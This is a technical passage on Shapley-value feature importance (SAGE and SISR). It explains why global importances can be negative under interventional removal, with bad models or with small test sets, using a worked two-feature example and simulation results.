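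Attributions can also be tested against results that were not used to compute them. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random feature sets and checked whether the total importance of each set predicted the new model's loss. On German credit data, also with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, the correlation was 0.957 for SAGE values, which are ordinary Shapley values on the cross-entropy scale, and 0.954 for importance scores based on each feature alone. SAGE values therefore predicted loss well there, but hardly better than a much simpler method. On images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as features, the correlation for SAGE was only 0.487. Running this test with SISR's contributions would show whether the learned scale improves predictions about new models.

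### Why a global importance can be negative

A negative Shapley value means that the payoff of at least one coalition falls when the feature joins. An increasing transformation can't create such a fall but can give it more weight. If the values for the Charles River and for pregnancies are exact, some coalitions already had a higher loss with these features than without them on the first scale.

Under certain conditions, exact payoffs can't fall when a feature is added. Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE values are never negative for squared error or cross-entropy if the model is optimal and removal is conditional. This is because learning another feature can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, measures squared error against the model's own full prediction instead of the outcome,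 so conditional values can't be negative for any model.

With real outcomes, a bad model can easily cause negative values. If the outcome is x and the model predicts −x, the model does better without the feature. Overfitting can have a similar but milder effect. The negative value is then correct and useful, and an attribution of 0 would hide the problem. For instance, Covert and colleagues deliberately shifted the month by one in a bank's test data, and the month's SAGE value fell sharply, which would have led an analyst to the error.

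Interventional removal can produce negative values even when the model is perfect. She used it for the housing and credit data. Suppose the outcome is x₁ − 0.5x₂, the model predicts it exactly, and the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With squared error, the results are:

| Removal | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.10 | −0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55, −0.20 |
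| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.25, 0.10 |

Someone with a high x₂ usually has a high x₁ too, and therefore a high outcome. Interventional removal fills in an average x₁ regardless, so the prediction goes down when it should go up. In a correct linear model, the interventional value of a feature equals the covariance between its term, here −0.5x₂, and the full prediction. This value is negative whenever the term tends to fall as the prediction rises.

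A small test set can also push a feature's value below 0. Covert and colleagues kept 100 of the 1,000 credit applicants for testing, and She followed their setup. If a model gives one applicant's true class a probability of 0.01, that applicant's cross-entropy is 4.6 and adds 0.046 to the average over 100 people. A model that ignores every feature has an average loss of only about 0.61, so one confident mistake can raise the average by more than a weak feature lowers it.

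In Gnasso's simulations with 500 cases, the two irrelevant features had average estimates of about −0.01, although the true values were 0. Accurate estimates of 0 should fall on both sides of it, so the negative values are not a fault in the method. The 95% confidence intervals were about 0.08 wide, so estimates this small could not be distinguished from 0. The intervals were less reliable when two features had a correlation of 0.9, containing the true values of those features only 73% and 68% of the time.

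For the negative value of length of residence in the credit data, She suspects the sampling of coalitions, which covered about 0.1% of the total. This is plausible because, when Shapley values come from a regression on sampled coalitions, as in KernelSHAP, an exactly additive payoff gives the right values from any adequate sample, so the sampling error comes entirely from the non-additive part. An exponential can enlarge that part, which may be why the negative value grew. But SISR used the same 1,000 coalitions, so its near-zero value for length of residence could also contain sampling error. Evaluating several thousand more coalitions would show whether the negative value disappears without a transformation.
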